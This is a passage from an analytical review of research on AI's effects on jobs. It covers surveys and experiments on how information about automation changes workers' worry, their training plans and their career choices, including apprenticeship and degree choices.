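Dixon's survey suggests that AI created twice as many jobs as it destroyed, but this ratio is probably too high because the survey covered only people who had a job in the summer of 2026. The sample excluded anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another, but could include nearly everyone who had taken a job created by AI.

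The unemployment rate was 4.1% at the time, which suggests roughly how many people were left out. In a labour force of 1,000 people, 959 would have a job, and about 29 of them would say they had lost an earlier one to AI. If a quarter of the 41 unemployed people had also lost a job to AI, the total would be about 39, or 3.9% of the labour force. If all 41 had, it would be 7%. These figures exclude people who had given up looking for work. Leaving out people without jobs makes the comparison between losses and gains unreliable, but it is unlikely to hide mass displacement.

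The 6% figure looks too high if we take the question literally. Dixon gave AI data labeller and AI compliance specialist as examples of new jobs. According to Autor and colleagues, 6% is also the share of American workers who hold technology-linked job titles introduced since 1970. AI can hardly have created as many new kinds of job in three years as all technologies did in half a century. Some respondents probably counted an ordinary job in which they now use AI, or a position that was new at their firm.

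Careless answers are also a problem when the true share is small. If 2% of respondents clicked "yes" without reading properly, they would account for most of the 3% who reported losing a job. Respondents chose to join YouGov's online panel, so they may differ even from other workers of the same age, sex and education.

### Can workers tell whether AI was the cause?

Dixon points out that workers cannot easily tell whether AI caused a change in their job, because they would have to know what would have happened without it.

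Workers can sometimes see that automation took their jobs, as when a company closes its translation department and gives the work to software. But a translator at an agency may lose her job because a client has started using AI, while her manager mentions only falling orders, so she would probably answer "no". Another company may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, perhaps because that sounds better to investors than weak sales, and its former employees would answer "yes". Since both mistakes are plausible, we cannot tell whether the 3% is too high or too low. It also leaves out applicants who were never hired because a firm bought software instead. They did not lose a job, and they would usually have no way of knowing that one had existed.

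Promotions are harder to attribute to AI. A person who is good with AI tools may also be ambitious and quick to learn, and could have been promoted without them. Dixon asked only whether respondents believed their promotion was related to AI, so the 9% is a reasonable measure of how many people think AI has helped their career, but a poor measure of how many it has helped.

Workers can still be right on average about whether large changes have happened. What Danish chatbot users said about their pay, for example, was consistent with official records. In Dixon's survey, the large majorities who answered "no" to each question are more informative than the small differences between 3%, 6% and 9%. Those majorities agree with the executives, nearly all of whom reported no effect on employment.

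### The same forecast with different tasks

An employment forecast is a net figure, so it does not show how many tasks people expect to lose or gain. Two firms with 1,000 employees each could both expect AI to reduce employment by 1.2%. One expects software to take over the work of 12 people and nothing else to change. The other expects software to take over the work of 100 people, and plans to employ 88 to check its output, maintain it and deal with new legal duties. Their executives would give the same forecast, although the second firm will have to retrain or replace far more of its staff.

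AI News argues that such totals miss new jobs in areas such as model oversight, data governance and prompt engineering. They do miss jobs at firms that do not exist yet, which Yotzov and colleagues left out. Yotzov and colleagues also did not ask executives to predict the jobs that might result if AI made people richer and led them to spend more. But an executive who expects to add an oversight job at an existing firm should already have included it in the forecast of the firm's employees. The total is net of lost jobs, so it does not show these new jobs separately.

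A forecast of job growth is equally ambiguous. The American employees who expected it may have been thinking of new tasks, or only of more customers and more of their existing work. The public's pessimism is also compatible with the German tax advisers' near-unanimous view that automation has created quality assurance work. A person can expect AI to bring many new tasks and still expect fewer jobs, if the new tasks take less time than the old ones did.

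## Workers told about automation: effects on worry, training and career plans

A payroll clerk who expects software to take over most of her tasks has a reason to learn something new. If she also expects automation to create tasks for people, she may worry less and put off training. By this argument, warnings about displacement lead workers to train, while news about new tasks reassures them and makes them less likely to do so.

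The argument can fail if worried workers intend to train but never do, or if reassured workers train as much as before. It can also fail because news about new tasks helps people prepare only if they know which skills those tasks need.

Before ChatGPT's launch, economists ran three experiments that gave workers different information about automation. In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) told German workers how much of the work in their occupation could be done by machines. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) gave American workers a figure for the risk of losing their job to automation. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) told people in Germany and the United States that new technology does not necessarily reduce total employment.

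| | Lergetporer and colleagues | Golin and Rauh | Arntz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 3,012 in Germany | 4,284 in the United States | 5,147 in both countries |
| Date | May and June 2022 | March and April 2022 | February and March 2019 |
| Message | Automatability of own occupation | Risk of job loss in own occupation | No fall in total employment |
| Worry | Rose | Not measured after the message | Fell for the economy, no clear change for own job |
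| Plans to train | Rose | No detectable change | No detectable change on average |
| Plans to change occupation | Rose | No detectable change | No detectable change on average |

### German workers and their occupation's score

Lergetporer and colleagues added their experiment to an annual online survey on education policy. Respondents picked their occupation from a list and guessed what share of its core tasks machines could do. A random half then read the official Job-Futuromat score, which reflected the technology of 2019. Brüll and colleagues later showed the same measure to tax advisers.

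Of the workers, 67.5% guessed too low, 21.4% guessed too high, and the rest came within five points. In occupations with a score of at least 50%, the median guess was 30% and the median score was 75%. In the other occupations, the median guess was 20% and the median score was 25%. Workers in highly automatable occupations guessed only slightly higher than everybody else even though their occupations scored much higher, so most of them guessed far too low.

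The researchers then asked respondents about their own jobs, which can differ from the occupation as a whole. In highly automatable occupations, workers who had not seen the score thought machines could do 30.3% of their own core tasks. Reading the score raised this estimate by 12.9 points, but it remained far below the official figure. In the other occupations, reading the score lowered the estimate by 2.4 points.

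Worry rose by 0.16 standard deviations in highly automatable occupations, mainly because more people feared that technology would replace many of their tasks or that their job would disappear. The score also made workers more likely to expect different tasks, shorter hours and more work with computers, but not more demanding tasks. They expected their work to change as well as shrink, although they had read only about tasks that machines could take over.

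Lergetporer and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to take a course of at least 120 hours within two years, and how likely to retrain for a new occupation. Among workers in highly automatable occupations, the control group put the chance of taking a course at 37.6%, and being told the score raised this by 4.6 percentage points. It also raised the chance of retraining by 5.2 points, from about 26%, and made these workers willing to give up an additional 2.6% of their pay during a course. The control group as a whole would have given up 9.6%.

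In the other occupations, the score had no detectable effect on any of these plans. The three economists argue that workers in automatable jobs train less partly because they don't know how automatable their jobs are. They have good evidence that the score increased these plans in highly automatable occupations. The evidence is weaker that the effect was larger there than elsewhere, because that difference is no longer significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested.

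Among people who had not seen a score, the stated chance of taking a course rose with the share of their job they thought could be automated, up to about 50%. Beyond that it fell, while the stated chance of retraining kept rising. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense. A bookkeeper who thinks software will do a third of her work may want to get better at the rest, but if she thinks it will do 90%, she may see little point in learning more bookkeeping. A strong enough warning could therefore reduce training for people's current jobs.

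### American workers and the risk of losing their job

Golin and Rauh asked people aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots and AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. About 38% of respondents put the risk above 50%, and 18% put it at zero. Among occupations, the perceived risk was highest in food preparation and serving, at 47%, and lowest in community and social services, at just over 20%. It also reached nearly 50% among people under 40 in the top tenth of earners.

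Half of the respondents then saw, next to their own guess, the average answer that workers in their occupation had given to the same question in May 2020. Some read that this figure came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, who had in fact analysed the data, and others that it reflected the views of people in similar jobs. The stated source made no clear difference.

This figure is an average of other workers' guesses, unlike the Job-Futuromat score. The occupational averages were not very stable, with a correlation of only 0.35 between 2020 and 2022. On average, the figure was only 2.4 points above respondents' own guesses, so simply comparing informed and uninformed workers would reveal little. Golin and Rauh instead estimated how the effect changed with the gap between the figure and each person's guess. A waiter who guessed 20% and read 47% received bad news of 27 points,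 while one who guessed 70% received good news of 23 points.

Bad news did not make workers more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation, and the sample was large enough for this result to be informative. For the largest possible gap, 100 points, the 95% interval for the effect on an index of retraining, changing occupation and joining a union runs from about −0.18 to +0.17 standard deviations.

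People in the control group who feared automation more were much more likely to plan all three responses. Without the experiment, this correlation could be mistaken for an effect of fear on retraining. People who fear for their job may also be unhappy in it or worried about money, and may plan to leave for those reasons.

Bad news did affect what workers wanted from unions and the government. When the figure they were given was at least 50 points above their own guess, their stated chance of joining or staying in a union rose by 9.3 percentage points, and they wanted an average income tax rate four points higher. The universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) they favoured roughly doubled on a logarithmic measure, which gives a lot of weight to people who moved from nothing to a small amount. Although they did not seem to be planning to retrain themselves, their support for government-funded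 adult training also appeared to rise, by close to ten points. This last estimate is less certain.

Workers can also protect themselves by withholding what they know. *Labor as Capital* describes an online experiment with 1,039 employed Americans, some of whom watched a video on how companies can use workplace data to train AI systems. It argues that reluctance to share knowledge is rational when an employer may use that knowledge to build a replacement. If so, worry about automation could reduce training, because experienced employees would have a reason not to teach colleagues in ways that leave a record.

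### Why the German and American results differ

The content of the messages may explain part of the difference. A job whose tasks are scored for automation may still survive in a different form, and a course could help workers adapt to it. A figure for job loss gives workers less reason to get better at their current job. It should give them more reason to look for a different occupation, but the American workers did not plan to do that either.

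Training is also easier to pay for in Germany, where the Federal Employment Agency can cover up to 100% of the cost of courses longer than 120 hours. German workers had more reason to believe what they read, because experts had assessed the tasks. The American question about plans covered ten years, while the German one covered only two. Researchers would have to give both messages to workers in the same country to find out which of these differences matters, and nobody seems to have done so.

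### The message that total employment has not fallen

Arntz and colleagues found that in both countries, more than half of the control group expected automation to raise unemployment, and only about 10% expected it to lower unemployment. A little over a quarter feared becoming unemployed themselves within five years. The two beliefs were almost unrelated, with a correlation below 0.1.

One randomly chosen group read that digital technology "does not necessarily lead to a decline in employment", because it can make a firm more competitive and so increase its demand for workers. The message cited Graetz and Michaels, who found that industrial robots had no significant effect on total hours worked across 17 countries. Another group read that more qualified workers had displaced less qualified ones. This message changed little, probably because about 90% of people already expected automation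 to affect social groups unequally.

The reassuring message reduced concern about rising unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations, roughly the gap between Americans who trust their government and those who do not. Readers also became less concerned about the prospects of skilled workers, but no less concerned about those of unskilled workers. Worry about their own jobs fell slightly, but the change could be due to chance.

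The researchers then asked respondents whether they would be willing to take further training, and whether they would change occupation or accept lower pay if they lost their job. On average, the message did not change these answers or the policies people wanted. With groups of this size, the study had a 97% chance of detecting an average effect as large as the one on unemployment concerns, so the message is unlikely to have made people substantially less willing to train.

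The average combines results that differed with people's earlier beliefs. At the start, respondents had said whether they expected technological progress to raise the value of human work, lower it or leave it largely unchanged.

| Earlier belief about the value of human work | Concern about unemployment | Demand for government support |
|---|---|---|
| It will rise | No change | Fell |
| It will stay about the same | Fell | Rose somewhat |
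| It will fall | Fell | No change |

Concern fell among the people who had most reason to revise their views. Demand for policy rose somewhat in the middle group, even though that group had become less worried. Arntz and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have started to see automation as a problem that governments can manage. But nobody had predicted this increase, and the subgroups are small. Willingness to train barely changed in any of the three groups, though optimists may have become more willing to accept lower pay.

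Four weeks later, 2,225 of the American respondents answered a follow-up survey, but the results don't show whether the effect had lasted, possibly because the control group's views had changed in the meantime.

This message comes closest to telling workers that gains offset losses, but it describes only the productivity effect and doesn't mention new tasks. A reader could believe all of it and still expect to do the same tasks as before.

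### Does worry lead to training or only to plans?

In one small test of behaviour, the German experiment let respondents ask for information about courses, funding and providers at the end of the survey. Only 38.6% did, which left room for an increase, but those who had read their occupation's score were no more likely to ask. Asking committed them to nothing, since the information just appeared at the end of the survey, according to the experiment's registration, *The substitutability potential of jobs and workers' labor-market expectations* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2022).

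Their plans may still have been sincere, since some workers may already know where to find courses and others may ask their employer. But looking for information is the easiest step towards training, so if the score had made people serious about training, at least some more of them should have looked. The score also did not make them more likely to say that people in their own occupation would need more training, which is odd if it had convinced them that they needed more themselves. Some respondents may have raised their stated chance of training because it seemed the sensible answer after reading a high score.

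The stated chances also look too high. On average, workers put their chance of taking a 120-hour course within two years at 41%. Such a course takes three full working weeks, but most training in Germany takes place within companies, where the average course lasts 29 hours. Lergetporer and colleagues cite Heß and colleagues, who found that 27% of workers with the most routine tasks and 41% of those with fewer routine tasks took part in further training.

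About 77% of workers said training was a good way to keep up with structural change, so ignorance of its benefits is not the main obstacle. Telling workers that their jobs are automatable does not remove the obstacles they reported, which were being unable to afford training (45%), lack of support from their employer (45%) and lack of time (35%).

Employers could remove some of these obstacles. Many German tax advisers say they plan training on automation, although the question also covered spending on software. In the United States, *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing, and Employers Aren’t Preparing Employees* (2026), published by Jobs for the Future (JFF), reports a survey from late 2025 in which just over a third of workers said their employer gave them the training, guidance or opportunities they needed to use AI. That share had fallen by almost ten percentage points in a year, even though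 worry had grown. JFF is a non-profit that promotes training, so it has an interest in the subject.

Course records would miss some of the ways workers learn. According to JFF (2026), people learn about AI more from YouTube and their own experiments than from education providers, and have trouble finding good instruction. An employee who spends her evenings trying out a chatbot is training in a sense, but she might truthfully answer "no" if asked about a 120-hour course.

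Research on students suggests that better information can change decisions as well as intentions. In *What Jobs Come to Mind?*, Conlon and Patel (2023) corrected American first-year students' beliefs about which jobs different degrees lead to. This changed the subjects the students intended to study and the courses they enrolled in, though the effect on enrollment was estimated less precisely. The study was not about AI. Students also have to choose courses anyway, so they can act on new information more easily than employees, who would first have to find time and money for training.

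There is evidence that a warning about tasks can raise workers' intentions to train, but no experiment has yet shown that a warning about automation leads them to complete more training.

### Does reassurance make people prepare less?

Arntz and colleagues found that people who read the reassuring message were, on average, no less willing to train. On its own, this is a limited test of whether reassurance discourages training. The message reduced readers' worry about the economy but hardly changed how they saw their own risk, so those who feared for their jobs still had as much reason to train as before.

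Golin and Rauh's experiment is a better test of personal reassurance. Nearly half of their informed respondents read a figure below their own guess, sometimes by 50 points or more. These respondents did not become less likely to plan retraining. The German workers in less automatable occupations also kept their plans unchanged, but their estimates fell by only 2.4 points, which is too little to tell us much.

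Reassuring workers about automation might not make them train less, because many people train for better pay or more interesting work, or because their employer requires it. If fear of automation was never their main motive, removing some of that fear would change little.

The prospect of new tasks probably doesn't reassure people either. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses two surveys of about 1,300 American household heads, in December 2024 and December 2025. In 2025, fear of losing one's own job to AI was most common in consumer services (23%), leisure services (21%) and firm services (15%). Many workers in these industries also expected AI to create new positions (37% in consumer services, 55% in leisure services and 54% in firm services). Expecting new positions did not remove worry from these industries, but the figures are industry averages,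 so the workers who worried may not have been the ones who expected new positions.

Workers can believe that automation will create new jobs and still doubt that they will get one. New tasks can also be a burden. An estimated 19% of workers who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI had made them more productive said they faced new and unmanageable expectations at work, compared with 9% of those who agreed most strongly.

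### Fear and pay demands since ChatGPT

In the Boston Fed's surveys, the share of workers worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5% in 2024 to just over 10% in 2025. A much larger share, 60%, expected layoffs or fewer workers in their industry.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers in March 2026 how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, but about half of those who did not use AI at work put the chance below 5%. The average is also hard to reconcile with a New York Fed survey in which workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within one year at 13%, which implies about 24% over two years. If both averages are taken literally, AI would account for most of the risk of job loss.

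Hartley and colleagues find that these fears are "not borne out", since neither layoffs nor job adverts had changed significantly more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. That is fair for the period they studied, but the workers were predicting what would happen by early 2028, so past layoffs cannot show that the workers were wrong.

Fear was higher among people who used AI more. Ten extra hours of use a week were associated with an increase of 3.2 percentage points, even among similar people in the same broad occupation. The researchers infer that workers learn from using AI how much of their job it can do. Fear could also lead to more use, because workers who fear being replaced have a reason to practise with the tools. If that explains part of the pattern, worry does lead to some learning that surveys about courses would miss.

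Workers with above-average fear were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics or designing technology, while those with less fear more often used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who use AI to draft text see it as help with their work, but programmers who use it to write code see it doing the central task of their job.

In the Boston Fed's data, worry varied with whether workers thought AI had made them more productive. About 21% of those who were neutral feared for their jobs, compared with about 6% of those who strongly agreed and 6% of those who strongly disagreed. Most of those who strongly disagreed had not handed any tasks to AI. Those who strongly agreed had handed over more tasks than others, yet few feared for their jobs, perhaps because they had time for more valuable work or because they were already good at their jobs.

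An estimated 14% of these confident workers said that AI had made them more likely to ask for a raise, compared with 1.9% to 6.4% in the other groups. The Boston Fed says this could push wages up, but only 6% of workers were in the confident group. By these estimates, they would make up at most about a third of the workers who ask for a raise because of AI. The survey also recorded only intentions, and employers may refuse the requests.

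Workers who fear displacement may accept lower pay, as suggested by the Germans who would give up more of their pay during training. If confident workers ask for raises and worried ones do not, AI could widen pay differences within an occupation even if average pay stays the same. So far, the only evidence for this is a correlation between answers in the same survey.

Evidence on job search is thin. Hartley and colleagues cite research in which workers changed how they looked for jobs when they thought a layoff was likely, whatever the cause. *AI Enabled Job Markets* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, in which about a quarter fewer took part when they learned that AI would match them with employers. The experiment measured real behaviour, but the jobseekers were reacting to how employers would find them and how many others they would compete with, so it does not show what people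 do when they expect AI to take over their tasks.

### Do workers know what to train for?

Lergetporer and colleagues asked which occupation respondents would choose if they had to retrain. Those who had read their own occupation's score chose occupations that were no less automatable and no better paid than those the control group chose. Workers in highly automatable occupations may have become slightly more likely to choose lower-paid jobs. They had learned that their own occupation was automatable, but nothing about the alternatives. If they misjudged their own occupation's automatability by 45 points, they probably misjudged that of other occupations too.

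A clerk who leaves a highly automatable job and spends months retraining for another one like it may face the same problem again. A warning that leads more people to plan retraining, without telling them which jobs to move into, could therefore harm some of them.

Later surveys also suggest that workers want to learn but are unsure what to train for. *Most US Workers Fear Obsolescence In AI Era* (Prenori, 2026) describes a survey by the testing organisation ETS in which 71% of American workers said they were developing new skills, while 75% had no clear idea what the jobs of 2035 would involve. Nobody can know this precisely, but the uncertainty makes it difficult to choose a long course.

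When firms create tasks, such as checking a system's output, workers may need knowledge of their own trade more than knowledge of AI. A course in writing prompts would not replace experience with the trade's routine tasks. WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* describes a survey in which most workers agreed that such tasks build the skills junior employees need for more advanced ones.

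### Apprenticeships

Young people choosing an occupation can respond more freely than people who already have one. In Switzerland, many teenagers apply for apprenticeships through one national website, so researchers can track their searches instead of surveying them. In *This Time It's Different*, Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2023) found a strong and lasting decline in searches for some apprenticeships after ChatGPT's launch. According to Swissinfo, interest fell by 18% for office and commercial apprenticeships, but by only 3% for those in the manual and routine occupations that experts had considered most at risk.

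Searches fell most for occupations that require language and thinking. This makes AI a more convincing cause than the timing alone would, since other things also changed after November 2022. The pattern matches later expert assessments of what language models can do. Teenagers reacted before those assessments existed, so at least some of them had understood which tasks the new technology threatened. They seem to have known what to avoid, which is easier than knowing which new tasks to prepare for.

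A later version of *This time it's different* reports that the number of signed apprenticeship contracts did not fall. Firms can still fill every place from a smaller pool if there are more applicants than places. But the quality of applicants declined, particularly for commercial employee apprenticeships, the most common kind in Switzerland, so expectations of automation had changed who entered the occupation.

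If stronger candidates continue to stay away, firms may automate more of the work, which would help bring about the change teenagers feared. There is no evidence yet that this has happened.

### Degrees

American students report similar doubts about their subjects. In a poll described in Briefly's *More students in these majors are switching due to AI*, 14% had thought "a great deal" about changing their field of study because of AI's effect on jobs, and another 33% "a fair amount". In *College students wary of the job market are changing course*, Gecker and Sanders (2026) describe students looking for subjects that AI cannot make obsolete. One had chosen business analytics two years earlier but then saw that AI could easily do the basic statistics and coding she was learning.

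Students may think about changing subject without doing so, because a change can mean an extra year of fees. EIG's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* gives other reasons why students might not avoid degrees that lead to occupations exposed to AI. AI's effect on jobs is still unclear, universities may change what they teach, and the occupations may gain new tasks for graduates. A student who expects programmers to spend their time designing and checking systems could reasonably keep studying computer science.

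Avoiding a subject and staying in it can therefore both be reasonable responses to AI. Falling enrolment would show that students expect less work in a field. Enrolment could also stay stable even if students had taken AI into account, because some may expect new tasks to replace the old ones.

### Experiments that mention new tasks

No published experiment appears to tell workers which new tasks to expect in their own occupation and then measure whether they train. *Automation and AI Research Project*, a research plan by Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, comes close. Some respondents would read about a manufacturer whose new technology replaces factory workers but creates jobs for specialists in AI, big data and machine learning. The numbers of winners and losers would vary. However, the researchers planned to ask whether people supported the firm's decision and what the government should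 do, not whether they would seek training themselves. The new jobs also go to highly skilled specialists, so a factory worker would have little reason to feel reassured.

Newer experiments focus on people who have not yet started work. *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices* registers a study that measures whether Chinese high school students see AI as replacing people or complementing them. The study was due to run until the end of 2026. Chuan (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, plans to tell students at a large American university how generative AI has changed various occupations, while a control group reads something unrelated. The study will then use university records to track the students' courses, choice of subject and graduation, and employment data to track what jobs they get.

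Following students' records would test whether information changes behaviour, which the three earlier experiments could not do. A similar study of employees would need at least two messages to test the argument about new tasks. One group of payroll clerks could read a list of their tasks that software can do. Another could read the same list plus a description of the checking and client work that comparable offices now give their clerks, and the skills this work requires. Records of completed courses would show whether the additional information made clerks train less or helped them choose useful courses.
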